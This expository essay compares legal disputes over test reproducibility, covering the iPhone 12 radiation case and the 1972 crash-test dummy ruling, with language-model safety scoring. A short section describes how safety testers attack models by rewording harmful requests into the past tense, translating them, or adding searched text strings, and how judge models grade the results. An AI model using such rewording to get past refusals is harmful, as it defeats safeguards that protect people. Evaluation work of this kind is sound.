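# Reproducible test results in law: from crash-test dummies to language-model safety scores

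## What it means for a test result to be reproducible

A test result is reproducible when a different laboratory, with different staff and a different copy of the instrument, tests the same product and gets nearly the same number. Product regulations often set a numerical limit, name a test, and let a regulator act against any product that fails. Reproducibility matters most when a product passes the company's test but fails the regulator's, and someone has to decide which result counts. Companies and governments now also score language models, the programs behind chatbots, for safety, and it is far from clear that those scores could withstand such a dispute.

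Apple and the French radio regulator, the Agence nationale des fréquences (ANFR), had a dispute of this kind over the iPhone 12. A European standard limits the specific absorption rate (SAR), the rate at which a hand or other limb absorbs radio energy from a phone, to 4 watts per kilogram. The phone had passed when Apple tested it with a notified body (an organisation that an EU member state designates to assess products). In July 2022 a laboratory working for the ANFR measured 5.615 watts per kilogram.

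The recitals of the later EU decision, reproduced by the Norwegian site Europalov in *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsbeslutning (EU) 2025/1760* (2025), describe what happened next. Apple objected that the laboratory had clamped the phone tightly against the artificial body used in the test. The phone lowers its power when it detects movement, and the clamp kept it still. Apple proposed a new procedure with a 1 mm gap and a motor to shake the phone, but the regulator rejected it as artificial. Apple then proposed leaving no gap and pressing the volume button every 20 seconds. The regulator accepted, and in August 2023 the laboratory measured 5.740. The regulator's own laboratory tested another iPhone 12 by the same procedure, and that phone also failed.

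France ordered the iPhone 12 off the market in September 2023. Apple replied that it had supplied results from its own and independent laboratories showing compliance (The Irish Times, *Apple disputes French radiation findings on its iPhone 12 model*, 2023). Ireland's regulator sided with Apple based on the notified body's result, without testing a phone itself. The European Commission found the French withdrawal justified in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1760* (2025).

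The two French readings were taken a year apart under different procedures, yet they differ by only about 2%, and both exceed the limit by 40% or more. Random laboratory scatter is a poor explanation for an excess that large. It seems much more likely that the two sides tested the phone in different states, which is roughly what Apple argued. Apple later issued software that holds the power down permanently, and ANFR then reported 3.94, which passes by only about half the difference between the two earlier readings.

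### The vocabulary, on a kitchen scale

Suppose a cook weighs a bag of flour, labelled 1,000 g, on a kitchen scale. The cook first has to decide whether to measure the flour alone or the flour and the bag, and at what dampness, since flour takes up water from the air. The exact quantity to be measured, with its conditions, is the **measurand**. JCGM (2012), the joint committee of international bodies that maintains the official vocabulary of measurement, defines it as the "quantity intended to be measured". A scale will show a number even if that number is for a quantity nobody intended to measure. No definition of a measurand is ever complete. If the label doesn't specify the dampness, even perfect scales can disagree, because the flour may be damper at one weighing than at another. JCGM calls the uncertainty left by an incomplete definition "definitional uncertainty".

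The cook now weighs the bag five times in a row and reads 1,003, 1,004, 1,003, 1,002 and 1,003 g. The closeness of these readings, taken by the same person on the same scale in the same kitchen within a few minutes, is the scale's **repeatability**. The cook then takes the bag to several shops, where the shopkeepers' scales read 1,003, 996, 1,001 and 1,008 g. The closeness of these readings is the **reproducibility** of the weighing, which is usually worse than repeatability because more has changed. According to NIST (1994), the US standards institute, a statement about reproducibility is valid only if it specifies what changed, such as the scale, the operator, the place, the day or the method. Engineers at the US road safety agency, for example, pay particular attention to changing the dummy. Rhule, Rhule and Donnelly, in *The Process of Evalution and Documentation of Crash Test Dummies*,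 describe checking whether each dummy gives repeatable responses and then whether all the dummies respond alike.

A kitchen scale can give five close readings and still be wrong. Suppose the cook borrows a brass weight of exactly 1,000 g and the scale repeatedly shows 1,003 g. The scale has a **bias** of about 3 g, a steady error in one direction. Weighing the flour repeatedly would not reveal this error, because the cook needs something outside the scale for comparison. In **calibration**, the cook weighs several known weights, records what the scale shows for each and how uncertain the figures are, and uses the record to convert later readings into results. A reading of 1,003 g for the flour then becomes a result of 1,000 g. JCGM warns against confusing calibration with adjustment, which would mean turning a screw until the display shows the right figure. A calibrated scale can still read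 3 g high, as long as its user corrects for the error.

The correction is never perfect. The brass weight has its own error, the readings still scatter a little, and the dampness of the flour is a guess. A result should therefore include a **measurement uncertainty**, such as 1,000 g give or take 4 g, with 95% confidence.

Uncertainty helps us judge whether two results disagree. Suppose two shops correct for their biases and report 1,003 g and 996 g, each with a standard uncertainty (one standard deviation) of 2 g. If their errors are unrelated, the standard uncertainty of the difference is the square root of 2² + 2², or about 2.8 g. Many laboratories would tolerate a difference of up to twice that, about 5.7 g. These results differ by 7 g, so they are incompatible in JCGM's sense. Weighing the flour again on the same two scales will probably not resolve the disagreement. One shop may have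 understated its uncertainty, the flour may have dried out on the way, or the shops may have weighed different things, perhaps one with the bag and one without. The iPhone dispute was largely of this last kind.

A **round-robin test** measures how much shops in general disagree. The organiser sends the same sealed bag, or closely matched bags, to every shop with the same written instructions, and collects the readings. Statisticians have standard formulas for estimating from those readings how much any two shops can be expected to disagree. The organiser has to run the test before a dispute for it to be of much use, because a regulator uses the results to judge how much of a failing margin could be ordinary disagreement between competent shops.

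**Accreditation** is a judgment about the shop, not about any particular bag it weighs. IUPAC's *accreditation of a laboratory*, an entry in its dictionary of chemical terms, describes it as a third party's formal attestation that a laboratory is competent for specific tasks. An assessor checks the training of the staff, the calibration and upkeep of the equipment, and whether the methods suit their purpose. Since January 2026 one body has been the international authority for the whole system, according to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. Regulators publicly cite accreditation to support their findings. ANFR, in *Temporary withdrawal from the market of the iPhone 12 for non-compliance*, pointed out that an accredited laboratory had tested the 141 phones in its recent checks. But an accredited shop can still misread a scale, and accreditation for weighing doesn't show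 that a shop can measure dampness.

### Attacking the rule and attacking the result

A company that fails a test can go to court in two ways. The first is to attack the rule by arguing that its test is too vague to be lawful. Suppose a law requires a bag to hold 1,000 g of flour, measured on "a suitable scale". If suitable scales disagree by 12 g, a miller cannot know in advance whether a bag is legal, because the inspector's scale may give a different weight from the miller's. The US vehicle safety act of 1966 requires standards in "objective terms", and in 1972 carmakers used those words to defeat a crash-test rule whose dummy did not give consistent results. The useful evidence in such a case is how much results vary between laboratories. A company that wins may free the whole industry from the rule until the regulator writes a better test.

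The other option is to accept the rule and challenge a single result. The miller agrees that 1,000 g is the limit and that the prescribed scale is a fair instrument, but says that this inspector's scale was out of calibration, or that the inspector weighed the wrong bag. The relevant evidence concerns that particular result, such as calibration certificates, laboratory records or a second test. A successful challenge overturns only that finding, and the rule remains in force.

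Apple mainly challenged the test result. According to the recitals, it blamed an erroneous implementation of the testing protocol and did not dispute the limit of 4 W/kg. Ireland also pointed to no shortcoming in the standard. But challenges to a result are not always easy to separate from challenges to a method. Apple's *Understanding iPhone 12 and SAR testing* objects that the French protocol applies the on-body limit to a phone even when it is lying on a static surface, and calls this inconsistent with international standards. That objection to the method would apply to any laboratory that used it, however careful. Apple still disagrees with the Commission, but it has accepted the decision and extended the software change to the whole EU.

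The order of events probably mattered as much as the argument. After the first test, Apple could say that the laboratory had set the phone up wrongly. The phone then failed a second test under Apple's own procedure, which left Apple with much less basis for objecting to the set-up.

### The same wrong answer everywhere

A reproducible result can still be wrong. Suppose every shop in town bought its scale from one factory, which set them all with the same faulty weight. In a round-robin test, the shops would get closely matching readings, all of them 20 g too high.

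If the law is meant to make sure that flour is fit to eat, weighing it will not help, even if the scales are perfectly accurate and the shops' results agree. A test has **validity** if it measures what the rule is meant to control. JCGM uses a related term, validation, for showing that the requirements a method meets are adequate for an intended use. Its example is a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water. The procedure may also be validated for human blood serum, but that requires more than showing that it works for water.

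Crash-test engineers distinguish reproducibility from biofidelity, which is how closely a dummy's response matches a human body's. Rhule and colleagues list biofidelity as a separate requirement alongside repeatability and reproducibility. A steel cylinder strapped into the driver's seat would presumably give very consistent readings, but they would be almost no use for predicting how a human chest responds to a crash.

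Much of the dispute over the iPhone was also about validity. The French regulator held that a phone touching the body represents foreseeable use, while Apple held that a phone clamped motionless against a flat surface does not represent a phone in a hand. Even if a hundred laboratories had measured 5.7 W/kg, that disagreement would have remained. Somebody has to decide which use of the phone the limit is there to protect before it makes sense to ask whether laboratories agree.

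Reproducibility is much easier to check than validity, because it requires only more laboratories and more copies of the instrument. Checking validity requires knowledge from outside the test, such as how people are hurt in real collisions. A test needs some reproducibility before anyone can establish its validity, because readings that scatter widely cannot track what the test is meant to measure, but a test can be reproducible without being valid.

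### How a language-model safety test works

A language model is a program that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A setting called **temperature** controls how random the choice is. If an answer has a 90% chance of starting with "Sorry" and a 10% chance of starting with "Sure", a model asked the same question repeatedly will usually refuse but occasionally answer.

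Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as for help in making a weapon. A safety test tries to find out how often the refusals fail. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out the usual steps:

1. The testers take a collection of harmful requests, typically 100 to 500 of them.
2. They apply an attack, a way of rewording or adding to each request so that the model is more likely to comply. Some attacks are as simple as putting the request into the past tense or translating it. Others use a program to search for a string of text that works.
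3. The model generates an answer.
4. A grader decides whether the answer gives what it should have withheld. The grader is commonly a second language model, known as a **judge model**.

The result is the **attack success rate**, the share of attempts that the grader marks as successful. If 60 of 200 attempts succeed, the rate is 30%.

The measurand of an attack success rate, meaning the exact quantity being measured, needs careful definition. One tester may allow a single attempt per request, while another allows many attempts and counts the attack as successful if any of them works, so their rates are not comparable. The definition of "harmful" is also unsettled. Beyer and colleagues argue that no universally valid definition exists, and note that one widely used test collection includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some jurisdictions.

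A grader's verdict may not be a measurement. Under JCGM's 2012 vocabulary, measurement does not apply to properties without magnitude, such as the colour of a paint sample, and a bare verdict of "harmful" or "not harmful" seems to be one of these. Counting does qualify as measurement, so an attack success rate is a measurement based on judgments that fall outside the official definition. The draft fourth edition, ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), which went to a vote between April and July 2026, adds a chapter on examining such properties, with separate terms for the uncertainty and calibration of an examination.

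The rate can change while the model stays the same. One source of variation is sampling, the random choice of words, which affects repeatability because a tester who repeats the same request may get an answer instead of a refusal. Another is the prompt and settings, including the wording of the request, any standing instructions the software places before it, and the numerical precision at which the model runs. Two laboratories can easily differ on these without noticing. A third is grading, since two graders can read the same answer and disagree about whether the attack succeeded.

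## 1966–1973: a court strikes down a crash-test dummy

The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court whose territory includes Michigan, the centre of the American car industry, ruled against the crash-test dummy in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972). The vehicle safety act of 1966 required every safety standard for new cars to be practicable, meet the need for safety and "be stated in objective terms". The case depended on the last requirement. A committee of the House of Representatives had explained that it meant measurements should settle whether a car complied, "without recourse to any subjective determination".

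The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote the standards, and its most ambitious was Standard 208. This began in 1967 as an uncontroversial rule that carmakers install seat belts, but few Americans wore them. According to the evidence before the court, 20 to 30% of people used lap belts and only 1 to 5% used a lap and shoulder belt together. From 1969 NHTSA therefore worked towards requiring "passive" restraints, which protect occupants without their having to do anything. In practice that meant airbags. The March 1971 version let carmakers choose among several options at first, but from August 1975 it required new cars to protect every occupant passively.

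To check a car, a laboratory would drive it into a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour with dummies in the seats and read the instruments inside them. The chest's deceleration could not exceed 60 g, or sixty times the acceleration of gravity, except for very brief peaks. The force on the upper leg could not exceed 1,400 pounds. The head had a maximum "severity index" of 1,000, calculated from the strength and duration of the deceleration. The full passive requirement added angled, side and rollover tests.

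### A research tool becomes a legal instrument

NHTSA required a dummy that conformed to J963, a guideline from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), rather than designing its own. The guideline, *Anthropomorphic Test Device for Dynamic Testing* (1968), described a figure that simulates the human body "only in size, shape, mass, and kinematics" (how its parts move). According to *The First Standard Automotive Crash Dummy* (Starkey, Young and colleagues, 1969), the engineers who drafted J963 had worked for nearly three years with limited data. In May 1971, two months after NHTSA issued its rule, SAE's dummy subcommittee recorded that J963 was meant to specify a research tool and could serve only as a guide.

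Chrysler, Jeep, American Motors, Ford and an association of car importers asked the court to review the rule. The court rejected most of their arguments. All three judges held that NHTSA could demand technology that carmakers had not yet perfected, that airbags were practicable, and that the agency was entitled to prefer them to belts.

NHTSA argued that the judges should check only whether it had followed the correct procedure and considered the comments rationally. Judge John Peck, who wrote for the majority, refused. He reasoned that if the court did not examine the substance of the standard now, a carmaker facing a fine could later argue that the standard was not objective, and the industry might wait years for the Supreme Court to settle the point. The carmakers could therefore challenge the standard itself before NHTSA had failed any car under it.

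### What the majority meant by "objective"

The Sixth Circuit gave its decision on 5 December 1972. Peck began with the carmaker's position. The act made each company responsible for its cars' compliance, with penalties of up to $1,000 a car and $400,000 in total, and a court could also stop sales. Unless the rule defined the test properly, a company whose car passed in its own laboratory had no assurance that it would pass in NHTSA's. Peck then set three conditions for an objective test:

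1. It must be "capable of producing identical results when test conditions are exactly duplicated".
2. Compliance must be "decisively demonstrable", meaning that carrying out a rational test procedure settles the matter.
3. Compliance must depend on readings from instruments and not on "the subjective opinions of human beings".

Peck took this definition from the Center for Auto Safety, a campaigning group that sided with NHTSA in the case. The Center had offered it in earlier comments to the agency complaining about J963. It had said that anyone who wanted a dummy would have to hire an engineer to finish the design, and that two carmakers would be unlikely to test with matching dummies unless they bought from the same source. By 1972 the Center was warning the judges that striking down the standard because of its test would let the tail wag the dog. Peck replied that the dog was the injury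 limits and the test procedures, and the tail was whatever hardware a carmaker chose to meet them.

### Neck, chest and head

The majority found at least three faults in the dummy, and simple physics shows why they mattered. An instrument in the dummy's chest or head records how abruptly that part slows down. If an object slows evenly, its deceleration is the square of its speed divided by twice the distance it takes to stop. Stopping from 30 miles per hour in 16 cm means about 57 g, which would pass the chest limit, while stopping in 14 cm means about 66 g, which would fail. In a real crash the front of the car crumples and the dummy doesn't slow evenly, but a couple of centimetres of extra give in the dummy could still plausibly decide the result.

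J963 did not adequately specify the flexibility of the neck, which could range from very stiff to very flexible. When a restraint stops the chest, the head keeps moving, and the neck determines how far it swings and how abruptly it stops. The same car could therefore produce quite different head readings with two dummies that both met J963.

The fault in the chest was subtler, because J963 did include a test for the chest. The test measured dynamic spring rate, or how hard the chest pushes back when compressed, using a procedure that Starkey and colleagues had worked out by experiment. The procedure allowed variations, so manufacturers could build chests of rather different stiffness that all passed. A stiffer chest compresses less, so the instrument behind it stops over a shorter distance and records a higher deceleration. The majority concluded that peak chest deceleration could vary widely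 between two dummies that both met J963.

J963 specified little more for the head than a structure shaped like a human head, with a cavity for instruments and a pliable covering. It did not specify how thick the covering should be or how it should behave when struck. The instruments give a lower reading under a thick, soft covering, which acts as padding, than under a thin, hard one.

Manufacturers were already using this freedom. *Third Generation of Automotive Test Dummies* (1970) announced a dummy that complied with all of J963 but had a completely new head and a new type of neck that responded more like a human one. It may well have been better than its predecessors, but a carmaker using the old design and a regulator using the new one would both have been following the rule.

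The evidence was thinner than the outcome might suggest. The opinion gives no figure for how far two dummies had disagreed in matched crashes. Peck relied on gaps in the document and on expert opinion. A federal laboratory had reported that J963 was not definite enough to describe a dummy adequately. Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory had tentatively concluded that existing dummies could achieve "a degree of repeatability", but it also wanted a fuller specification. These findings are compatible, because repeatability does not guarantee reproducibility. NHTSA might have had a stronger case if it had crashed several dummies in matched cars and shown that they agreed to within a few per cent. Instead, it had conceded when it first proposed J963 that the specifications "may not provide totally reproducible results", and it defended them as the best available.

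### The agency's two defences

NHTSA's first defence was that better specifications were on the way. Peck thought this obviously inadequate, because a company cannot develop a restraint without a reliable way of testing it. The final deadline was still more than two and a half years off, but carmakers design well ahead. In July 1972 Peugeot told NHTSA that it could not finish testing restraints for its 1973 models, because it did not know how the dummy's neck was supposed to respond. Hofferberth (1972) replied for the agency in *FMVSS Interpretation*, enclosing the specification for a dummy that NHTSA was planning to buy and warning that the eventual regulation might differ. Peugeot could use any dummy that met Standard 208 in the meantime, but it still did not know which neck NHTSA would use.

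The second defence went back to a meeting in July 1971, where Ford's lawyer asked what would happen if a car passed Ford's test but failed NHTSA's only because the dummies differed slightly. The agency's acting administrator, Charles Hartman, answered by letter that NHTSA would hold an inquiry. If it concluded that the difference in results was "entirely due" to the dummies, and that Ford's tests and dummies fully conformed to the standard, it would not use its own result as grounds for finding that the car had failed. NHTSA made a similar promise to the whole industry in October 1971.

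Peck called the promise "illusory" because it required the agency to make as many as three subjective judgments, including the decisive one about whether the dummies had caused the difference. An objective standard could not depend on an "agency investigation".

The word is a little unfair to NHTSA, which had admitted the problem in writing and offered to give up some of its own findings because of it. But the promise would have been very hard to apply. A crash test destroys the car, so nobody could repeat the same crash with the other dummy. NHTSA could have crashed a second car of the same model, but any difference between the two cars would have affected the comparison. The agency would also have been deciding whether to excuse a failure it had just recorded. Its promise included no figure for how much results varied between lawful dummies. If NHTSA had measured that, it could have replaced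 the inquiry with a numerical rule, such as disregarding any failure by less than that amount.

Peck also noted that NHTSA could remedy the problem itself. The agency had said in October 1971 that it could legally "freeze" the dummy's design with blueprints and complete equipment specifications, but that this did not seem desirable yet.

### Judge Miller's dissent

Judge William Miller agreed with the majority about airbags and belts but disagreed with almost everything it said about the dummy. He pointed out that the act authorises the government to work with others on developing safety standards and, as a separate item, methods of testing whether cars comply with them. He concluded that Congress knew the difference, and it had applied the word "objective" only to standards. In Miller's view, the standard consisted of the injury limits, such as 60 g at the chest. He considered those limits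 objective and the dummy a separate matter that NHTSA could go on refining.

Miller also found what looks like an inconsistency in the majority's reasoning. The act requires standards to regulate a car's performance, not its design. Peck had accepted that NHTSA could specify the dummy's design by blueprint because the dummy was only a test instrument. Miller could not see why the dummy was outside the standard when the court considered the limit on regulating design, but part of it when the court considered whether the standard was objective.

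Miller also thought the definition of "objective" was too broad, and would have read the word as "measurable". Peck had confined the definition to "the context of this case", but Miller thought it unrealistic to give a word in a statute a meaning that applied to only one case. He gave the example of the rollover test, in which the dummies had to stay inside the car and an inspector would check this by looking. Since no instrument was involved, the majority's third condition seemed to rule out that test too. Peck answered in a footnote that simple visual observation is objective if it leaves no room for disagreement about the result. This is sensible, but it replaces a requirement for instruments with a requirement for agreement. Grading whether a chatbot's answer is harmful would often fail even this relaxed requirement, because the people doing it often disagree.

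Miller's last argument was that carmakers should share the work of developing the dummy. The section on cooperation covers "private agencies", and a Senate report shows that Congress meant carmakers. The manufacturers' association had also asked Congress to say that standards and "methods of testing for compliance" should use techniques that were available or soon could be, but Congress declined. Peck relied on that refusal when he held that NHTSA could demand new safety devices, and Miller argued that it applied just as much to new testing devices. Nobody had needed a sophisticated dummy before the airbag, so the two would have to be developed together. In Miller's view, NHTSA owed the industry only a complete specification a reasonable time before the deadline. He thought the majority had indefinitely postponed a device that promised to save lives, while more than 50,000 Americans a year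 were dying on the roads.

The weak point in this case is that it separates the limit from the dummy. That works well for the Senate report's example, brake performance, because a car's stopping distance is the same whichever tape measure the inspector uses. But in a crash test, the dummy's chest is part of what is being measured. Without a specification for the chest, the rule limits the deceleration of an undefined object to 60 g. Miller argued that objectivity comes in degrees and that a somewhat less objective test can still produce valid results. That is true, but it is hard to apply to a test that allows the dummy's neck to have any stiffness.

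Miller's argument about sharing the work is more persuasive. General Motors, which was not a party to the case, had already sent NHTSA suggested changes and additions to J963. Carmakers would have a conflict of interest if they wrote the test they had to pass, but NHTSA could have used their engineering and kept the final decision. Miller and the majority were also closer on timing than they sound, since both expected carmakers to receive a full specification a reasonable time in advance. If NHTSA was late, the majority's ruling would move the deadline, while Miller would have kept it and trusted the agency to act in time.

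### Can two crash tests give identical results?

Taken literally, the majority's first condition either cannot be met or excludes almost no test. No laboratory can exactly duplicate a crash, because the second car has slightly different welds and the dummy sits a few millimetres from where the last one sat. If a laboratory somehow did duplicate everything, including the dummy's neck, it should get the same result from almost any mechanical test, even a badly designed one. The condition is useful only once somebody decides which features of the test the rule must fix, and how tightly.

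Hartman had similarly written to Ford that it was "difficult if not impossible" to specify every relevant condition and eliminate every permissible variation. He was right, and the same is true of every physical test a regulator might use. But this doesn't justify J963, because NHTSA could have narrowed the range of permissible necks considerably without making them all identical.

Peck's wording loosens as the opinion goes on. He later refers to "uniform, repeatable and consistent" results, and in the final order only to comparable ones. NHTSA's engineers adopted a workable reading. Rhule and colleagues take "identical results" to mean repeatability and reproducibility. They describe how the agency tested several copies of an instrumented dummy leg, the Thor Lx, calculated the average response and accepted responses within 10% of it. The responses of two acceptable legs could therefore differ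 by up to 20% of the average. The majority never said how much variation between results would be too much, and carmakers and regulators were still arguing about it in later cases.

### The remedy, and Ford's second case

The majority struck out the paragraph of Standard 208 that prescribed the J963 dummy and left in force everything that did not depend on it. It sent the matter back to NHTSA, requiring any new specification to be in objective terms "which will assure comparable results among testing agencies" and the passive-restraint deadline to wait until a reasonable time after NHTSA issued one. The carmakers had also argued that the dummy was a poor predictor of what happens to a person. The majority did not decide that point because the dummy had already failed on consistency and could not be used. NHTSA published much more detailed specifications in 1973, in Part 572 of the federal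 regulations. SAE revised its guideline as *Anthropomorphic Test Device for Use in Dynamic Testing of Motor Vehicles* (1979) and has since cancelled it.

The same three judges had to work out the consequences almost at once, in the Sixth Circuit's *Ford Motor Company v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1973). In February 1972 NHTSA had allowed carmakers to fit seat belts with an ignition interlock instead of passive restraints in cars built between August 1973 and August 1975. The interlock stops the engine from starting until the people in front have buckled up. Ford and others had asked for this option, but Ford objected to the requirement that the belts for the driver and right front passenger meet the injury limits, measured with the J963 dummy.

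Both sides accepted that the first ruling disposed of the dummy test, but they disagreed about what remained. Ford said that without the injury limits there was no way to test those belts, so the whole amendment should go back to NHTSA. The agency said the belts would fall under Standard 209, the ordinary seat-belt standard, which covers properties such as breaking strength and how far the webbing may stretch. The judges found the arguments almost evenly balanced and chose the practical course. They struck out the injury limits for belts, kept the interlock, applied Standard 209 to all the belts and denied Ford's petition. In a footnote, they conceded that the injury criteria could be called invalid too, because they are readings from the invalid dummy. This counts against Miller's separation of limit and dummy.

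Together the two rulings led carmakers to fit interlocks to their 1974 models. Every other option for cars built after August 1973 had depended on the dummy, and the second ruling had just preserved the interlock option. Drivers hated interlocks. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, by the legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst, describes how complaints poured into Congress, which in 1974 barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks or any belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. Safety campaigners had estimated that interlocks might save 10,000 lives a year. For the time being, neither interlocks nor airbags were compulsory.

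## From 1973: how crash-test dummies are specified and calibrated

In 1973 NHTSA put specifications for crash-test dummies into federal law as Part 572 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The first was for the Hybrid II, which represents a man of average size. Later additions include a dummy representing a small woman and several side-impact dummies. The injury limits, such as the maximum deceleration of the chest, are in Part 571 with the vehicle standards. Judge Miller had argued in his dissent that the limit and the dummy were separate things. NHTSA put them in different parts of the regulations but gave both legal force.

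### Drawings, weights and a manual

When NHTSA adds a dummy to Part 572, it includes a full set of engineering drawings, which give the dimensions of every part and the weight and centre of gravity of each body segment. According to Rhule and colleagues, NHTSA first makes sure that the drawings are free of patents and other proprietary claims, so that anyone can use them. This deals with the Center for Auto Safety's old complaint about matching dummies. In principle, any competent manufacturer can now build a lawful dummy.

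NHTSA also checks the drawings against real dummies. It buys several, including at least one from each manufacturer, takes them completely apart and measures the pieces. If two manufacturers make a part differently and cannot agree on a compromise, NHTSA chooses the design.

The copies can be very close. For a dummy of a ten-year-old child, one company designed the upper half and another the lower half. They then exchanged drawings, and each built the half the other had designed. The specified head weight was 8.23 pounds, plus or minus 0.10, and the two heads weighed 8.25 and 8.16 pounds. Of the 32 segment weights recorded for the two dummies, only one was outside its tolerance, a left upper arm 0.02 pounds too light.

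Identical dummies can behave differently if technicians assemble them differently, so each dummy has a manual for assembly, disassembly and inspection. It shows how the parts fit together, where the sensor cables run and which signs of wear mean that a part needs replacing. Cables can spoil a test. NHTSA's *THOR-05F Repeatability and Reproducibility of Qualification Tests* (2025), which covers a new dummy of a small woman, reports that engineers discarded one neck result because a cable had probably pulled on the neck as it turned.

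Part 572 incorporates these documents by reference, so they have legal force although the regulation does not reprint them. The disadvantage is that NHTSA cannot quietly correct a bad part. In 2014 a carmakers' association petitioned for changes to the Hybrid III small female dummy, including its chest jacket, a zipped vinyl garment filled with foam that represents flesh. The Federal Register (2025) published the new jacket specifications more than ten years later, along with changes to the spine box, which had been producing a noise artifact. NHTSA (2025) then postponed the effective date to 20 March. Changing the specification this slowly gives carmakers a stable target but also leaves known faults in place.

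### A certification test, step by step

Drawings cannot fully determine how a dummy behaves, because two batches of rubber can have the same dimensions but different stiffness. Part 572 therefore also requires certification tests, which NHTSA now often calls qualification tests. Typically, a laboratory drops the head, strikes the chest or knee, or bends the neck in a prescribed way, and checks that the response falls within a set range.

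The neck was one of the parts that J963, the guideline the court rejected, had left open. NHTSA's test for bending the neck backwards on the new small female dummy closely resembles the one in Part 572 for the Hybrid III:

1. Technicians leave the parts for some hours in a room with controlled temperature and humidity, because rubber stiffens in the cold.
2. They bolt the base of the neck, with the head attached, to the bottom of a pendulum.
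3. They swing the pendulum into a 152.4 mm (6 inch) block of aluminium honeycomb at 5 metres per second. The speed may be off by no more than 0.05 metres per second.
4. The honeycomb crushes and stops the pendulum, while the head keeps moving and bends the neck. The pendulum must lose between 1.54 and 1.88 metres per second in the first 8 thousandths of a second, with further ranges at 16 and 24 thousandths.
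5. Sensors record the force and the bending moment (the turning effect) at the top of the neck, and how far and how fast the head rotates. The laboratory follows SAE's conventions for which direction counts as positive. It also filters out very rapid vibration, which could otherwise add a false spike to the peak reading.
6. The laboratory compares the peaks with the permitted ranges. The bending moment must be between 17.0 and 20.8 newton-metres and the rotation between 79.1 and 96.7 degrees. The force and the speed of rotation have ranges of their own.

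The limits on the pendulum are as important as the limits on the neck. If the pendulum stopped more sharply in one laboratory than in another, the same neck would give different readings, and a laboratory might replace a good part.

Laboratories typically run certification tests on the dummy immediately before and after a crash test. A dummy is most likely to break in a car that protects it badly, which is also when a carmaker will dispute the result. If the dummy passes both times, the carmaker will find it hard to blame the result on a cracked rib or a softened neck. If it passes before the crash and fails afterwards, someone has to work out whether the damaged part broke before or after the peak reading.

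Certifying a dummy differs from calibrating the kitchen scale because the laboratory does not correct later readings. A cook who knows that the scale reads 3 g high subtracts 3 g from each reading. If a dummy responds 8% above the target, it passes, and the laboratory uses its crash readings unadjusted. If it responds 12% above the target, it fails, and the laboratory checks its set-up and repairs or replaces parts until the dummy passes.

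### Why plus or minus 10%?

A dummy's leg is an engineered device with no known true response, so NHTSA sets its targets by testing copies, as it did with the Thor Lx. Its engineers first tried loading the leg slowly, but this took too long and was difficult to set up. They settled on three quick impacts: one to the heel, one to the ball of the foot, and one that rolls the ankle sideways. They ran each test three times on every leg, using legs from several manufacturers, and set the limits at 10% either side of the mean.

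The target is therefore a convention. If all the legs NHTSA tested had been too stiff, the target would be too stiff as well, and every later leg would have to match it. Test results would still be reproducible, but the leg could be a worse guide to human injuries.

NHTSA also chooses how wide the range is. For the new small female dummy, it considered setting the limits at two standard deviations either side of the mean, which would have narrowed almost every range. It kept 10% because most of the parts it had tested were brand new. Parts from other manufacturers or batches will differ a little more, and plastics age and wear. This seems reasonable, but it means the range reflects the difference NHTSA will tolerate, which is usually more than the difference it has measured.

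### Measuring the scatter

NHTSA measures how closely results agree with the coefficient of variation (CV):

CV = (standard deviation ÷ mean) × 100%

Engineers struck the forehead of one small female dummy five times and recorded peak forces of 4,812, 4,856, 4,857, 4,859 and 4,843 newtons. The mean is 4,845 newtons and the standard deviation is about 20, so the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is 0.4%.

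Historically, NHTSA has called a coefficient of variation (CV) of up to 5% excellent, above 5 to 8% good, above 8 to 10% marginal but acceptable, and above 10% poor. The 5% boundary suits a permitted range of 10% either side of the target, because about 95% of normally distributed readings fall within two standard deviations of their mean. A dummy with a CV of 5% and a mean close to the target will therefore nearly always pass.

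Engineers still have to use judgment, because dividing by a small mean can produce a high CV even when the results vary only slightly. For example, a dummy built for frontal crashes may record only a slight sideways force. Rhule and colleagues would not necessarily worry about a poor CV there, since that force matters little to the test.

They applied the bands to the ES-2re, a side-impact dummy. NHTSA ran every certification test five times on each of two copies, numbered 070 and 071. For each test, the CV of one dummy's five results measures its repeatability, and the CV of all ten results is NHTSA's measure of reproducibility.

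| Measurement | Dummy 070 | Dummy 071 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head drop, peak acceleration | 1.1% | 1.6% | 5.4% |
| Shoulder impact, impactor acceleration | 2.7% | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| Upper rib, deflection | 1.5% | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| Abdomen, peak force in the dummy | 6.9% | 3.8% | 6.4% |
| Pelvis, peak force at the pubic joint | 4.0% | 1.1% | 3.1% |

Across all 25 measurements, 70 of the 75 CVs were excellent, four were good and one was marginal. The head and shoulder CVs for both dummies together were both good, but they have different causes.

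Each dummy gave similar results across repeated head drops, so a combined CV of 5.4% is possible only if the two heads had clearly different averages. The figures imply that those averages were about 10% apart. If a carmaker tested with one head and the regulator with the other, repeating the test could make each more confident in a number that the other would never get. The difference between the copies is a bias, and neither side can detect it without testing the other's dummy.

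In the shoulder impact, most of the scatter came from variation between repeated tests of dummy 071. The combined figure could have arisen even if the two dummies' averages were close. More repeats would help, because random scatter tends to average out, and an engineer might also check that shoulder for a loose or worn part.

Two copies can show that a difference exists, but they give only a rough idea of how much a third or fourth would differ.

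### The small female dummy of 2025

The THOR-05F (Test Device for Human Occupant Restraint) represents a woman at the 5th percentile for size, so only about 5% of women are smaller. NHTSA and the manufacturer Humanetics built the first three between 2015 and 2018.

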